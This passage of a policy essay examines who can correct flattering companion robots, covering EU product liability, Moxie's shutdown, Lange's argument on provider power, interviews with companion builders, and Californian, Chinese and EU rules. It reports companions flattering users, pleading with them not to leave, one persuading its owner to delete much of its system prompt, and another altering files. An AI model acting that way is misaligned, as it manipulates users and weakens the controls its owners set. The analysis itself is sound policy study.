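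Several changes from the 1985 rules matter for companion robots:

- Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the device or on a server. A hosted model can count as a component of the bear, so a maker cannot avoid liability by pointing out that another company trained it.
- Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health.
- A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence now fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control.
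- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it back on the market takes on the liability of a manufacturer.

The change to that defence puts much of the product-safety view into law. If a toymaker sells a well-behaved bear in 2027 and a new model makes it clingy in 2028, the toymaker could not escape liability by proving that the bear behaved well when it was sold.

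However, the directive does not oblige anyone to issue an update. A company that fails to issue one may have to pay damages, but only if somebody can prove a qualifying harm. A woman who has drifted away from her sister after a year of agreeable conversation with a robot has lost something important, but she has no claim because she has no medical condition. A teenager with a diagnosed anxiety disorder might have a claim, but the family would still need to show that the robot caused the disorder, when school, home life and a phone are also plausible causes. Courts may order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is already likely. These powers will help when the language model is opaque, but they won't establish why a teenager became anxious.

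A court would also have to decide that flattery is a defect, meaning that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Many people expect a companion to be nice to them. The family's best evidence might be the maker's advertising, if the company promised that the robot would support a child's emotional growth.

### A kit sold without a model

All of these duties work best when one company sells a finished product. Suppose instead that in 2028 a man in Belgium buys a desktop robot as a kit. The kit has motors, microphones and an app that can load any language model, but it doesn't include a model. He downloads a free fine-tuned model that plays an adoring friend and sets the robot up for his mother, who lives with him. When she says her friends are using her, the robot agrees. She stops seeing them, and by spring a doctor is treating her for depression.

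The mother has suffered a kind of damage that the Product Liability Directive covers, so the question is who would have to pay.

The kit maker probably would not be liable. The kit worked as it should, and the maker never controlled the fine-tune. According to the directive's preamble, a maker does not consent to an added component merely because it made the addition technically possible or recommended a brand. The mother might have a stronger claim if the maker's own app had offered the fine-tune as a one-click install, because that looks more like supplying it.

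The hobbyist who published the fine-tune probably isn't liable under the directive either, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The hobbyist could lose that exemption by charging for the file, or by collecting users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

The developer of the original model may have released its weights for commercial reasons, so it might not qualify for the exemption. But the mother would have to trace her illness to a defect in the original model, which the hobbyist had retrained to be adoring.

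Her son made the decisive change, but the directive does not treat him as a manufacturer, because he neither sold the robot nor used it in a business. The General Product Safety Regulation also leaves out changes that consumers make for their own use. His mother could still sue him for carelessness under ordinary national law, though few mothers would.

So nobody probably owes her compensation without proof of fault. If the kit maker had installed the same free fine-tune before selling the robot, it could be liable for a defect in the fine-tune, even though the hobbyist who wrote it would still be exempt. A company that builds on free models therefore has good reason to test them first.

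The other laws don't get the mother a correction either. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the kit maker has to fix security holes in its own app. The Toy Safety Regulation would not apply to a robot designed for adults. The General Product Safety Regulation offers a little more, because a maker must consider separate items that people will foreseeably use with its product, including items that determine how it works. It is easy to foresee that people will use a language model with a talking robot. An authority might therefore expect the kit maker to warn buyers about companion models or suggest a tested one, but it could not expect the maker to change a file on the son's computer.

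### Should kit makers control what owners install?

A kit maker could answer the complaint that it has no power over the robot's behaviour by blocking every model it had not approved. But the kit would become a closed product, and the owner could no longer replace a bad model with a better one without the maker's approval. A rule that held kit makers liable for anything their customers installed would push them to do this, and small firms selling open designs would probably be the first to give them up.

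It seems fairer to hold a kit maker responsible for its defaults: the model that the setup program suggests, the prompt that comes with it and the apps that the company promotes. Most people keep the defaults, as Reachy Mini's owners mostly do with Hugging Face's standard service, so a duty on defaults would cover most owners of such a robot and leave the rest free to experiment. It would not help the mother in Belgium, because her son did not keep the defaults.

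### When the maker goes out of business

Makers of companion robots are often young companies whose buyers lose interest quickly, and some will fail, as the maker of the children's robot Moxie did in 2024. A bankrupt company cannot write a safer prompt or honour a five-year support period. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker that is closing down to notify the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but this notice does not correct the robot's behaviour.

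EU law gives an injured person more options for compensation. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases against the company that stored and shipped the product. If every liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, member states may use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, but the directive does not require them to.

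If the company goes bankrupt, a robot with a hosted model usually stops talking when the servers shut down, which ends the flattery along with everything else the owner valued, but a robot with a local model keeps talking as it did before. If the company locked the software, the fault remains until the hardware wears out, but if the design is open, another company could take over the updates or the owner could install a better model.

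## The case for the owner

In December 2024 the company behind Moxie, a $799 robot for children, told customers that every Moxie would probably stop working within days. Families had paid for the robots, which were intact but could not hold a conversation without the company's servers.

Supporters of owner control want the person who lives with the robot to decide which model it runs and whether that model changes. Private conversations can then stay in the home, the robot can keep working if its maker goes out of business, and no company can suddenly change the robot's character. This also leaves the owner to correct any fault, which requires noticing it and wanting it fixed.

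### What Moxie's owners lost

Embodied, a US company, made Moxie for children aged 5 to 10. The robot told jokes, played games and talked with children about their feelings. An Axios reporter who tried it at home found that it gently referred sensitive topics to a trusted adult (*Moxie is an AI robot offering kids a supportive companion*, 2024). *I don't Want You to Die*, a study of the shutdown by Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), cites company figures showing that Moxie had held more than 4 million conversations since 2020.

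Embodied closed because its lead investor withdrew from a funding round at the last minute, Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* reported. The company said it could not afford refunds. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* reported that repairs and warranties also ended, and that customers on payment plans still owed the rest of the price. The article cited the closure as a reason to run AI on the device itself. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reported that some parents offered to pay far higher subscription fees, while others asked Embodied to publish the technology.

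Families may want to keep a robot for much longer than a start-up can support it. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 19 families with a reading robot. Four years later, 18 of them still had it, though the children had outgrown its purpose.

Moxie also illustrates the privacy argument. Embodied promised in *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (2020) that raw video would never leave the robot. But the Mozilla Foundation warned parents in its privacy review, *Moxie Robot*, that the robot recorded what a child said and shared it with companies such as Google and OpenAI. If the speech recognition and the language model both run at home, no company needs to receive the child's words.

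### OpenMoxie

After announcing the closure, Embodied released OpenMoxie, a program that let a family's own computer do much of the work of the company's servers. *OpenMoxie Release*, the company's announcement of the program, told owners to install a final update on the robot before the servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest. It told owners that they "assume full responsibility", offered no customer support, and directed questions to a Reddit thread and a TikTok video.

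Under the setup instructions copied in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, parents had to install Docker, a tool for running packaged software, and type commands into a terminal. They also needed an OpenAI account with credit. They could then set the robot's schedule, remove activities their child disliked and write simple conversations. But they lost the parents' app, which had reported weekly on the child's progress, and several activities, including Story Maker.

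OpenMoxie gave families only part of what supporters of owner control want. The server ran at home but used OpenAI's services to recognise speech and write replies, so the child's words still went to OpenAI. The company could also change or withdraw the model at any time.

It is unclear how much of Moxie's safety filtering survived. VideoSDK's directory entry *Moxierobot* says the original product had a filter called KidFilter. The OpenMoxie instructions don't mention a content filter, so a parent could not tell from them whether KidFilter still worked or whether the robot would still refer a child to a trusted adult. OpenAI's model had its own safety training, but that had not been enough in FoloToy's bear. If KidFilter was gone, parents had taken over the toymaker's job of restraining the model, probably without knowing it.

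### Who should have kept Moxie running?

Yang and colleagues showed 72 US adults a four-minute video of children reacting to the shutdown, then asked who was responsible for the children's distress. Participants most often blamed the company, for poor financial planning and for building a robot that could not work without its servers. Many also blamed parents, developers, marketers or the government. Democrats tended to blame the company and ask for legislation, while Republicans put more responsibility on parents, but the sample included only 14 Democrats and 16 Republicans.

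The survey also asked whether a company should have to keep such a service going once a child has bonded with the robot. Supporters and opponents were almost equal in number, and many people were unsure. Supporters suggested a final update that would preserve basic functions, a subscription of $10 a month, or free server software that families could run themselves. Opponents asked who would pay when the company was bankrupt, and some thought the attachment was unhealthy. The researchers surveyed the general public, so the results don't show what Moxie's owners wanted. Respondents had also just watched children cry, which may have made them unusually ready to blame someone.

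The suggestions about updates and server software resemble demands for a right to repair, which would entitle buyers to the parts, tools and software they need to keep a product working without its maker. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no jurisdiction had passed such a law for companion robots. They dismiss OpenMoxie as "damage control" and want robots to keep basic conversation, memories and play without a company's servers. They also suggest that companies arrange insurance, set money aside or write a transition plan before they sell a robot. Aaron's *What Happens When Robots Die?* argues that companies should plan a robot's shutdown the way they plan a product launch. *Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026), a study of Embodied's announcements and owners' reactions online, concludes that the company left parents to do the emotional and technical work of ending the relationship.

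A right to repair would help an owner who wanted to correct a robot's behaviour, since anyone with the server software could connect a less flattering model, but it would also let owners connect a more flattering one. Repair laws for washing machines avoid this problem because people agree on what a working washing machine does.

### Lange's argument against the provider's power

Moxie's owners lost their robot altogether. The philosopher Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, is more concerned with companions that stay in service while a company changes them. A conversation with a companion seems to involve two parties, but he counts three: the user, the AI system and the provider, meaning the company that deploys and maintains the system. He proposes three conditions that a relationship must meet before it can support the commitment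 and trust we expect of a friend:

- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the relationship and not from an outsider's specifications.
- **Non-Control:** nobody outside the relationship has the discretionary power to determine or alter how either party responds.
- **Non-Substitutability:** no outsider can replace, remake or remove either party while the relationship formally continues.

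An ordinary friendship meets all three conditions. So does a child's relationship with a nanny, because the parents can set her duties or dismiss her but can't change her temperament. A hosted companion meets none of them, because the provider specifies its character, can revise it at will, and can put a new model behind the same name and chat history.

Lange calls the result unilateral relationship revision power. A provider has this power when it can change the companion's behaviour from outside the relationship, where the user cannot hold the provider to account. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexual roleplay from its companion app, Replika, and users found their companions "cold" and "distant". They could complain to the companion, but Luka had made the change. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano supplies the words that Christian uses to woo Roxane.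 Even if Roxane knew about this, she could not hold Cyrano to account by talking to Christian.

Lange argues that the wrong lies in combining this kind of power with a design that invites users to treat the companion as a friend, not in the power itself. He uses the example of a financial adviser. If an adviser spends months winning a client's trust, she can't excuse herself by saying that she never promised anything, because people who deliberately encourage reliance take on obligations. If her firm scripted the approach, the firm has those obligations too. Even if the firm treats its clients fairly and gives notice of every change, he thinks it is wrong to encourage deep personal reliance on advisers whom the firm can reassign whenever it likes, because the firm has then invited expectations of stability that its own arrangements cannot support.

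He argues that companion companies do the same when they build in memory, warmth and lines such as "I'll always be here for you". The companion expresses care, but nobody in the conversation is bound by it. An outsider decides how the companion will treat what the user confides in it, and if an update feels like a betrayal, nobody in the conversation can apologise for it.

Lange calls such designs *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a weighty moral reason against them that other reasons can outweigh. They are wrong in this sense even without a harmful update, and a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't change that. Novelists also control characters whom readers love, but reading a novel doesn't involve months of two-way conversation that cultivate a friendship.

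The most doubtful step is the claim that users' expectations are warranted. Most people know that a company makes their companion and can change it. Lange replies that companies design companions so that this knowledge does not determine how people engage with them. That explains why a user might expect loyalty from a product, but it is less clear that the user is entitled to it.

His remedies are for providers, who should not let a companion make promises they won't honour. They should keep commercial interests out of decisions about its behaviour, and consider independent review of updates, compulsory notice periods and limits on making money from what users confide. If they cannot guarantee continuity, they should either not imply it or offer users help when a service ends, a portable conversation history, and advance notice of personality changes with time to opt out.

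Some of these remedies would make correction harder. Lange cites OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, as an example of the provider's power, and on his account reversing an update is a further use of that power. The reversal may still have been justified, given what ChatGPT was telling people. But a compulsory notice period would have delayed it, and an opt-out would have let the people who most enjoyed the flattery keep it. An exception for urgent safety fixes would help, although companies would be tempted to call any unpopular change an urgent safety fix.

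### Does a local model solve the problem?

Lange briefly considers a companion that runs locally and whose basic properties the user controls. He says it would not involve this power, because no outsider could revise it. One could infer from his argument that owners should correct harmful companions, but Lange doesn't argue this himself, and only part of the inference is justified.

A local model protects the owner from a company's sudden changes. As worded, Non-Control and Non-Substitutability rule out only the power of outsiders, so a companion that its user controls meets both. It less clearly meets Independence, because the owner writes its character and the developer's training still shapes every reply.

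But the owner now has the same power over the companion that the provider had. Suppose the woman who stopped answering her sister's calls installs a better model, which suggests she ring her sister. She can add a line to the system prompt telling it never to mention her sister again. A human friend could refuse, or raise the subject again a month later. Someone surrounded by flattery needs a companion that sometimes resists in this way, but the robot can't resist its owner's edits.

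Lange objects to what a company does to a user. If the woman edits the prompt herself, nobody has betrayed her, but she may still lose her sister. His argument therefore supports limiting companies' power over companions, but it gives little reason to expect that owners will correct them.

### What people do with the controls

The closest evidence on how owners use such power comes from *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, November 2026). The study covers companions that can act between conversations, for example by waking on a timer, writing a diary or messaging the user first. These companions were software, not robots, but the participants had built or modified them.

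The researchers first examined twelve open-source projects: four companions, four assistants, one system meant to be both, and three components such as memory tools. They read the code, prompts and documentation but did not run the software, so their findings cover what developers set up, not how the systems behaved.

Companions and assistants used similar mechanisms for different purposes. GAIA, an assistant, had instructions to record facts from what the user said and to exclude its own earlier claims. Miru, a companion, stored the model's unconfirmed impressions of the user. Under Miru's approach, a guess that the woman's sister is jealous could become a lasting note. Assistants generally needed a useful reason to send an unrequested message, whereas a long silence was enough for Miru to send a greeting.

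Feng and colleagues also found that a limit's reliability depended on where the developer put it. The model cannot override a limit enforced by ordinary program code. Code stops N.E.K.O, another companion, from contacting the user after a goodbye, and holds back notifications from the assistant Sentient during quiet hours. A limit written in a prompt, such as GAIA's instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined, works only if the model follows it. The add-on dylan-heartbeat has hardly any limit, because it normally sends whatever the model writes unless the model explicitly chooses to do nothing. A user can't tell which kind of limit a companion has by talking to it.

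The researchers then interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified a companion. Nine described theirs as a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience when they started. The women had added memory files, timers and tools to models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which they used through official apps or paid connections. None reported running a local model, so they controlled the prompts and memory but not the weights.

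These owners knew how their companions worked but still saw them as having wills of their own. One woman had set a timer to wake her companion, and once it looked up a school she had regretted not attending. She said she had programmed the waking, but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". Another woman's companion complained that its system prompt was too controlling and persuaded her to delete much of it, though she kept the right to step in when it made errors.

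The women did set limits, often after something had gone wrong. One gave her companion read-only access after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Another made hers delete and revise a forum post that revealed her occupation. A third required confirmation before hers spent money, and gave the technology's controllability as her reason rather than any accident. Feng and colleagues describe no woman setting a limit because her companion agreed with her too much or took up too much of her time.

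Ten women recruited through one social media platform, nearly all of them in love with their companions, can't represent robot owners in general, and the researchers did not ask specifically about flattery. But these users were unusually capable and attentive, and some of them restricted their companions only after visible damage, which flattery rarely causes.

The interviews also offer some support for local models. One woman's companion stopped interpreting its memories the way it used to, and she suspected that the company had changed the model. She tried repairing her code and lowering her expectations, then put the system aside for a while. If the weights had been on her own computer, she could have ruled out a change by the company.

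### Owners who do not want a correction

An owner who depends on a robot's flattery may be the person least likely to remove it. People tend to prefer flattering models, and a woman who has fallen out with her sister may be relieved when the robot takes her side. Defenders of owner control can answer that adults are free to choose bad company, and that a toymaker which profits from long conversations is hardly a more reliable guardian. Both points are fair, and they support her right to refuse a correction, but they don't make her more likely to get one.

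Owners could set limits in advance, while they are still wary. Feng and colleagues want developers to provide firm controls that ordinary people can use, including read-only modes, confirmation before an action, and refusals stored as rules that code enforces. An owner could then stop the robot from starting conversations after ten at night, and a persuasive reply from the robot at midnight would not change the setting.

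This would work better against some forms of dependence than against sycophancy. A program can easily check the time, but judging whether praise for a poem is excessive is harder, so a limit on praise would have to go into a prompt or rely on a second model to check the replies. The owner could also switch off any limit she had set, although having to open a settings page might give her time to reconsider.

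### Children and frail relatives

The person who controls a robot is not always the person who talks to it. Moxie, for example, was for young children, who should not be expected to choose its model. A parent may be good at correcting the robot's behaviour, because a parent who overhears it flattering a child does not share the child's pleasure in the flattery. But parents can act only on what they know about, and OpenMoxie removed the app they had used to follow their child's progress. Yang and colleagues recommend that companion robots show parents how often a child uses the robot and flag signs of dependence.

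An adult relative is a harder case. The man in Belgium who set up an adoring robot for his mother controls its prompt and model, and she doesn't. Lange writes about companies, but his argument seems to extend to the son, who can change how the robot treats her from outside her conversations with it. He could tell it to encourage her to see her friends, but he could also tell it to agree that she should sell the house. Unlike Replika's users, who could not confront Luka in person, she can confront her son, but only if she knows what he has done.

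It would help to adopt Feng and colleagues' suggestion that users should always be able to inspect and correct what a companion records about them, and to see any action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or a public post. In a shared household, everyone who talks to the robot should have that right, and should also be able to see its standing instructions. A mother with dementia might not be able to use this right, so someone other than her son would also need to check the robot's records, actions and instructions.

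### Owners who lack the skill

Yang and colleagues judged OpenMoxie too difficult for most families. Running a local model can still be fiddly in 2026. NVIDIA's guide to setting up an assistant with a private model, *Install a local-first AI agent*, has users free up graphics memory and, in some cases, edit a configuration file by hand. The six women who began without programming experience show that determined people can learn a good deal, but they used hosted models and badly wanted to improve their companion.

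Building a companion is also easier than finding out why it misbehaves. One of the women could not stop hers from choosing the wrong tools. She shortened the prompt and removed some tools but did not find the cause, and she eventually used another model more often. She at least knew something was wrong, because choosing the wrong tool produces an obvious error.

Owners do not have to make every repair themselves. Most drivers can't mend their brakes, but they can take the car to any competent garage, and a right to repair would let robot owners get help in the same way. However, drivers go to the garage because they hear the brakes squeal, whereas a person whose robot agrees with everything she says may think it is working perfectly and so not seek help.

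## The case for limits on sale and distribution

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that bans the sale of chatbot toys for children under 16 until 2031. It was one of 13 online child-safety bills he signed that day (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The ban applies regardless of how a toy behaves, even if it has passed every safety test.

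Supporters of limits on sale and distribution want to stop harmful companions before they reach the home. They reason that nobody can recall a model file from a private laptop, and that an owner who enjoys a robot's flattery may never look for a better model. Shops, app stores and model hubs are also far fewer than owners, so a government or a campaign group can pressure them. But a limit on sales does not itself change a robot that someone already owns. It leads to correction only if the threat of lost sales pushes a company to repair its product.

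### California's pause on chatbot toys

The legislature passed the ban as Senate Bill 867 (SB 867) by 39 votes to none in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, describes it in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* as a pause to give lawmakers time to write proper safety standards. The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now (2026), argued that companies should not use children as "experimental subjects" for new products.

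The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bars anyone from making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or offering one to a retailer. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and voice assistants that form no relationship with the user.

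The law sets an end date, 1 January 2031, but no start date. Most California laws without an urgency clause take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) lists no urgency clause for this bill, so the ban should begin on 1 January 2027, just after the Christmas season in which PIRG was warning parents about these toys.

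The first draft, from the California State Senate (2025), covered toys for children aged 12 and under. A later version covered everyone under 18, and the final one covers those under 16. Earlier wording also depended on what the manufacturer had designed or intended the product for, while the final law covers any physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by declaring that a toy bear is for adults if its advertisements show the bear in a nursery.

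The ban does not cover software alone, because a toy must be a physical product. This excludes a model on Hugging Face and an app that gives a robot the character of a talking bear. A desktop robot kit is a physical product, but it is not a toy under this definition if the company designs and markets it for adult hobbyists, even if a parent buys it for a nine-year-old.

The law does not explain what it means for a toy to "include" a chatbot, so it is difficult to apply to a kit that a company markets to children but sells without a language model. The seller could argue that a box containing only motors and a speaker included no chatbot, but a court might well disagree if the setup program downloaded a companion the first time a child switched the robot on.

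The law also applies to any person and has no exception for homemade toys. Read literally, it would stop a school club from building a talking robot for 12-year-olds to play with. A lawsuit against the club seems unlikely, since someone would first have to suffer an injury, but a careful teacher might still cancel the project.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) records that the California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy. The final text omits that protection, so shops have good reason to ask their suppliers what a talking toy contains.

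Families may keep the toys they already have, because the law bans possession only when someone intends to sell or exchange the toy. It also does not require recalls or repairs, so the ban will not improve what Alilo's rabbit says to children who already have one.

### Who is the "operator" of a companion at home?

California also regulates the chatbots themselves. Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which Newsom signed in October 2025, places duties on the "operator" of a companion chatbot platform. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. It must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from encouraging suicide and publish the details on its website. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

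The law defines an operator as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available" to a user in California. This definition is usually easy to apply to a hosted companion. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* explains that the duties fall on the company that offers the chatbot to Californians, even if it built the product on another company's model. FoloToy, not OpenAI, would therefore be the operator of FoloToy's bear.

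A local model may have no operator. Suppose a woman in Sacramento downloads a model and talks to it through her own robot. The model's developer published a file of weights, which has no conversation interface until someone adds one. The hub only stored the file, and it is hard to argue that the woman makes a platform available to herself.

The maker of the robot's app is a more plausible operator. SB 243 defines a platform as one that "allows a user to engage with companion chatbots", and an app that loads any companion the owner chooses seems to fit. That reading would give the app maker duties over models it has never seen.

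Read literally, the definition covers anyone who sets up the robot for another person, because they have made a companion available to a user. If the man in Belgium who gave his mother an adoring robot lived in California, he would have to publish a suicide-prevention protocol on his website and send the state an annual report. A court would probably avoid this odd result by reading the law as aimed at businesses, but the text contains no exception for families.

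### A law that mentions flattery

Newsom signed a more demanding law on the same day as the toy ban. Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, bears the name of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 and protect everyone under 18. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

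- using excessive praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context;
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support;
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions;
- asking for purchases as a condition of keeping up the relationship.

This addresses the behaviour at issue much more directly than the European product laws do. A prosecutor would not have to show that flattery had endangered anyone's health. When Miko 3 told a tester that it would feel very sad if she went away, it claimed an emotion and discouraged her from leaving. An operator would break the law if its companion regularly said such things to teenagers and the operator did nothing about it.

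Adam's Law also covers features outside the language model. By default, a child's companion must keep no lasting memory of earlier conversations and send no push notifications. It must limit the child to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent may change these settings. The memory rule has a partial exception for those aged 16 and over. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply these protections, including the rule on flattery, to everyone, so the law will also protect some adults.

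Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Operators must also commission independent audits, although those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Most companion start-ups will therefore not be required to have an outside audit for several years.

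The law could slow down some corrections. An operator has to assess the risks to children before it releases a "substantially modified" chatbot, and any update that materially changes how a chatbot performs counts as a substantial modification. A company that wanted to rewrite a system prompt quickly to make its chatbot less flattering, as OpenAI did in April 2025, might first have to document a risk assessment, and the law has no exception for urgent fixes. A sensible regulator would probably not punish a company for fixing a fault too quickly, but a cautious legal department might still delay the fix.

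OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. Its letter is some evidence that a large company can operate under the bill's requirements, but little evidence about whether a small toymaker or a hobbyist could.

Adam's Law is difficult to apply to local models for the same reason as SB 243. It defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, without SB 243's word "platform". It exempts universities and employers in some circumstances, but not parents. Read literally, it might require a father who installs a companion for his daughter to test the settings page on representative samples of children every two years. More realistically, the law could apply to a hobbyist who publishes a ready-to-run companion app and lets teenagers use it. It would not apply to an adult who sets up a flattering model for herself on her own laptop, because nobody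 else makes the companion available to her.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's rules protect adults whether or not a provider checks their age. Five government departments published the Interim Measures for AI human-like interaction services in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of talking. A companion toy that talks through a company's server would normally be covered.

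The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises Article 8 of the measures as forbidding "excessively catering to users", making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and damaging their relationships with real people. Because this English summary joins the three with "and", it is unclear whether excessive catering is forbidden when it damages no relationship. On either reading, there would be a strong case against a robot that encouraged a woman to stop answering her sister's calls.

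Providers may not design a companion to replace real social contact. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not keep the user talking. This prohibits the pleading that PIRG heard from Miko 3 and Grok. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind a user who shows signs of dependence how long the conversation has lasted. Children may not have virtual partners or family members.

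The measures also control distribution. A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator before launching a service, and again when it makes a significant technical change or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. BubblePal, with more than 250,000 units sold, would reach the monthly threshold if two in five buyers still used theirs. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it, and warn, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

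The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined at most 100,000 yuan. The maximum for a violation that harms someone's life or health is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), the retail price of roughly 500 Fuzozo toys. The authorities can also order the provider to stop the service, which is a much more serious threat to a company that sells nothing else.

None of this seems to reach private local use. The measures apply to services for "the public" in China, and a person who runs a model for herself provides no service to anyone. Latham & Watkins think that in-house use falls outside the scope, and that foreign providers probably do too. It is less clear whether the measures cover a developer that only publishes weights. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures for leaving unclear who is regulated, and propose separate duties for direct and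 indirect providers. Under their proposal, a developer whose weights are used in somebody else's companion might have some duties of its own.

A toymaker that puts a local model inside a toy supplies the public. It could build in a two-hour reminder and a polite goodbye, but the measures also require a provider to notice when a user is in danger and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A company can't do that if the conversation never leaves the toy. The measures may therefore push toymakers towards hosted models, which are easier to correct but less private.

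China's government also has its own aims. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, cites reports that a central motive for the crackdown was worry about falling birth rates, since people in love with chatbots may not marry and have children. A state that wants more marriages and a user who wants less flattery can support the same rule, but they may disagree about a widow who is content with her robot and does not want to remarry.

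### Manipulation and disclosure in the EU and the US

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that distort a person's behaviour by using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from this ban.

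A companion that talked a lonely pensioner into handing over his savings could well meet this test, but ordinary sycophancy rarely would. A model that agrees too readily because people rated agreement highly may involve no purposeful technique, and it would be hard to identify the decision that the flattery distorted. The Act also imposes no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A hobbyist who publishes an adoring fine-tune for free, outside any commercial activity, probably does not place it on the market in the Act's sense.

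The Act also requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. People are unlikely to mistake a small robot with antennas for a human being. In any case, disclosure is a weak remedy for dependence, because people can become attached to something they know is a program, as the women Feng and colleagues interviewed did.

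In the United States, members of Congress introduced the GUARD Act in autumn 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says the bill would require disclosure and ban AI companions for minors. It would go further than California's toy ban, which does not cover companions without a body. At the end of the 2025 legislative sessions, no state had banned chatbots for any age group. Newsom had just vetoed a California bill, AB 1064, that would have allowed companions for minors only if they were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. He feared that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". Eleven months later he signed the toy ban.

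### What shops can do

A retailer can remove a product from its website much faster than a legislature can ban it, because the retailer needs no vote. Giella reported in 2026 that Amazon had pulled AI toys over child-safety concerns. Campaigners do not think voluntary action is enough. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reported on 3 December that consumer advocates were urging states to ban the toys. Others have appealed directly to buyers, as Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) did in November.

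Withdrawing a toy from sale mainly affects future buyers. But a large online shop usually knows who bought the toy and how to reach them, so it can also pass on a warning or tell parents that an update is available. A model hub is less able to reach users because it may know only that somebody downloaded a file.

Shops can also influence repairs. FoloToy strengthened its safety rules while its toys were off sale. A retailer could make such repairs routine by refusing to relist a toy until an independent tester had confirmed the fix. This condition would have helped with Alilo's rabbit, which failed PIRG's tests twice. The tester would also need to check for flattery and emotional pressure, or a shop might relist a toy whose maker had only stopped it from talking about knives.

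Pressure from shops works only if a company wants to sell more toys and can change the ones it has already sold. If a shop stopped selling a kit because some owners ran flattering models on it, the kit maker could do little to satisfy the shop except lock the kit, and the models those owners ran would stay the same.

### What a model hub can do

The hub distributes a local model roughly as a shop sells a toy. It can refuse a file, put a warning on the page or remove the file later. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a forum notorious for hate speech. Copies that people had already downloaded still worked.

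Suppose 5,000 people have downloaded a fine-tune that plays a clingy partner, and the hub then removes it. New visitors can't get it from that page, and some will choose a better model instead. Setup programs that download the file automatically will fail, so an owner who buys a new computer may have to pick another model. The copies people have already downloaded will still work, and robots running them will behave as before. Other people may also have uploaded compressed versions under different names, which the hub has to find and remove separately.

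The hub would also need a rule that its staff could apply. Hateful posts are fairly easy to recognise in a model's training data, but a fine-tune for an affectionate character might serve a novelist, a lonely adult or someone practising difficult conversations, and its sample dialogues could look much the same in each case. A hub could run standard tests for sycophancy and show the scores on the download page, which would help owners choose without the hub having to decide which characters people may have. It could also rank flattering companions lower, since most people take a model from near the top of the list.

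Hugging Face lets publishers "gate" a model, so that people must share their username and email address before they can download it. A developer who later found a fault could then write to those users directly. The list would identify people, which a download count cannot do, but it would leave out anyone who got a copy elsewhere. It would also record who had downloaded a romantic companion, and many people would reasonably prefer that no such record exist.

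### The robot app store

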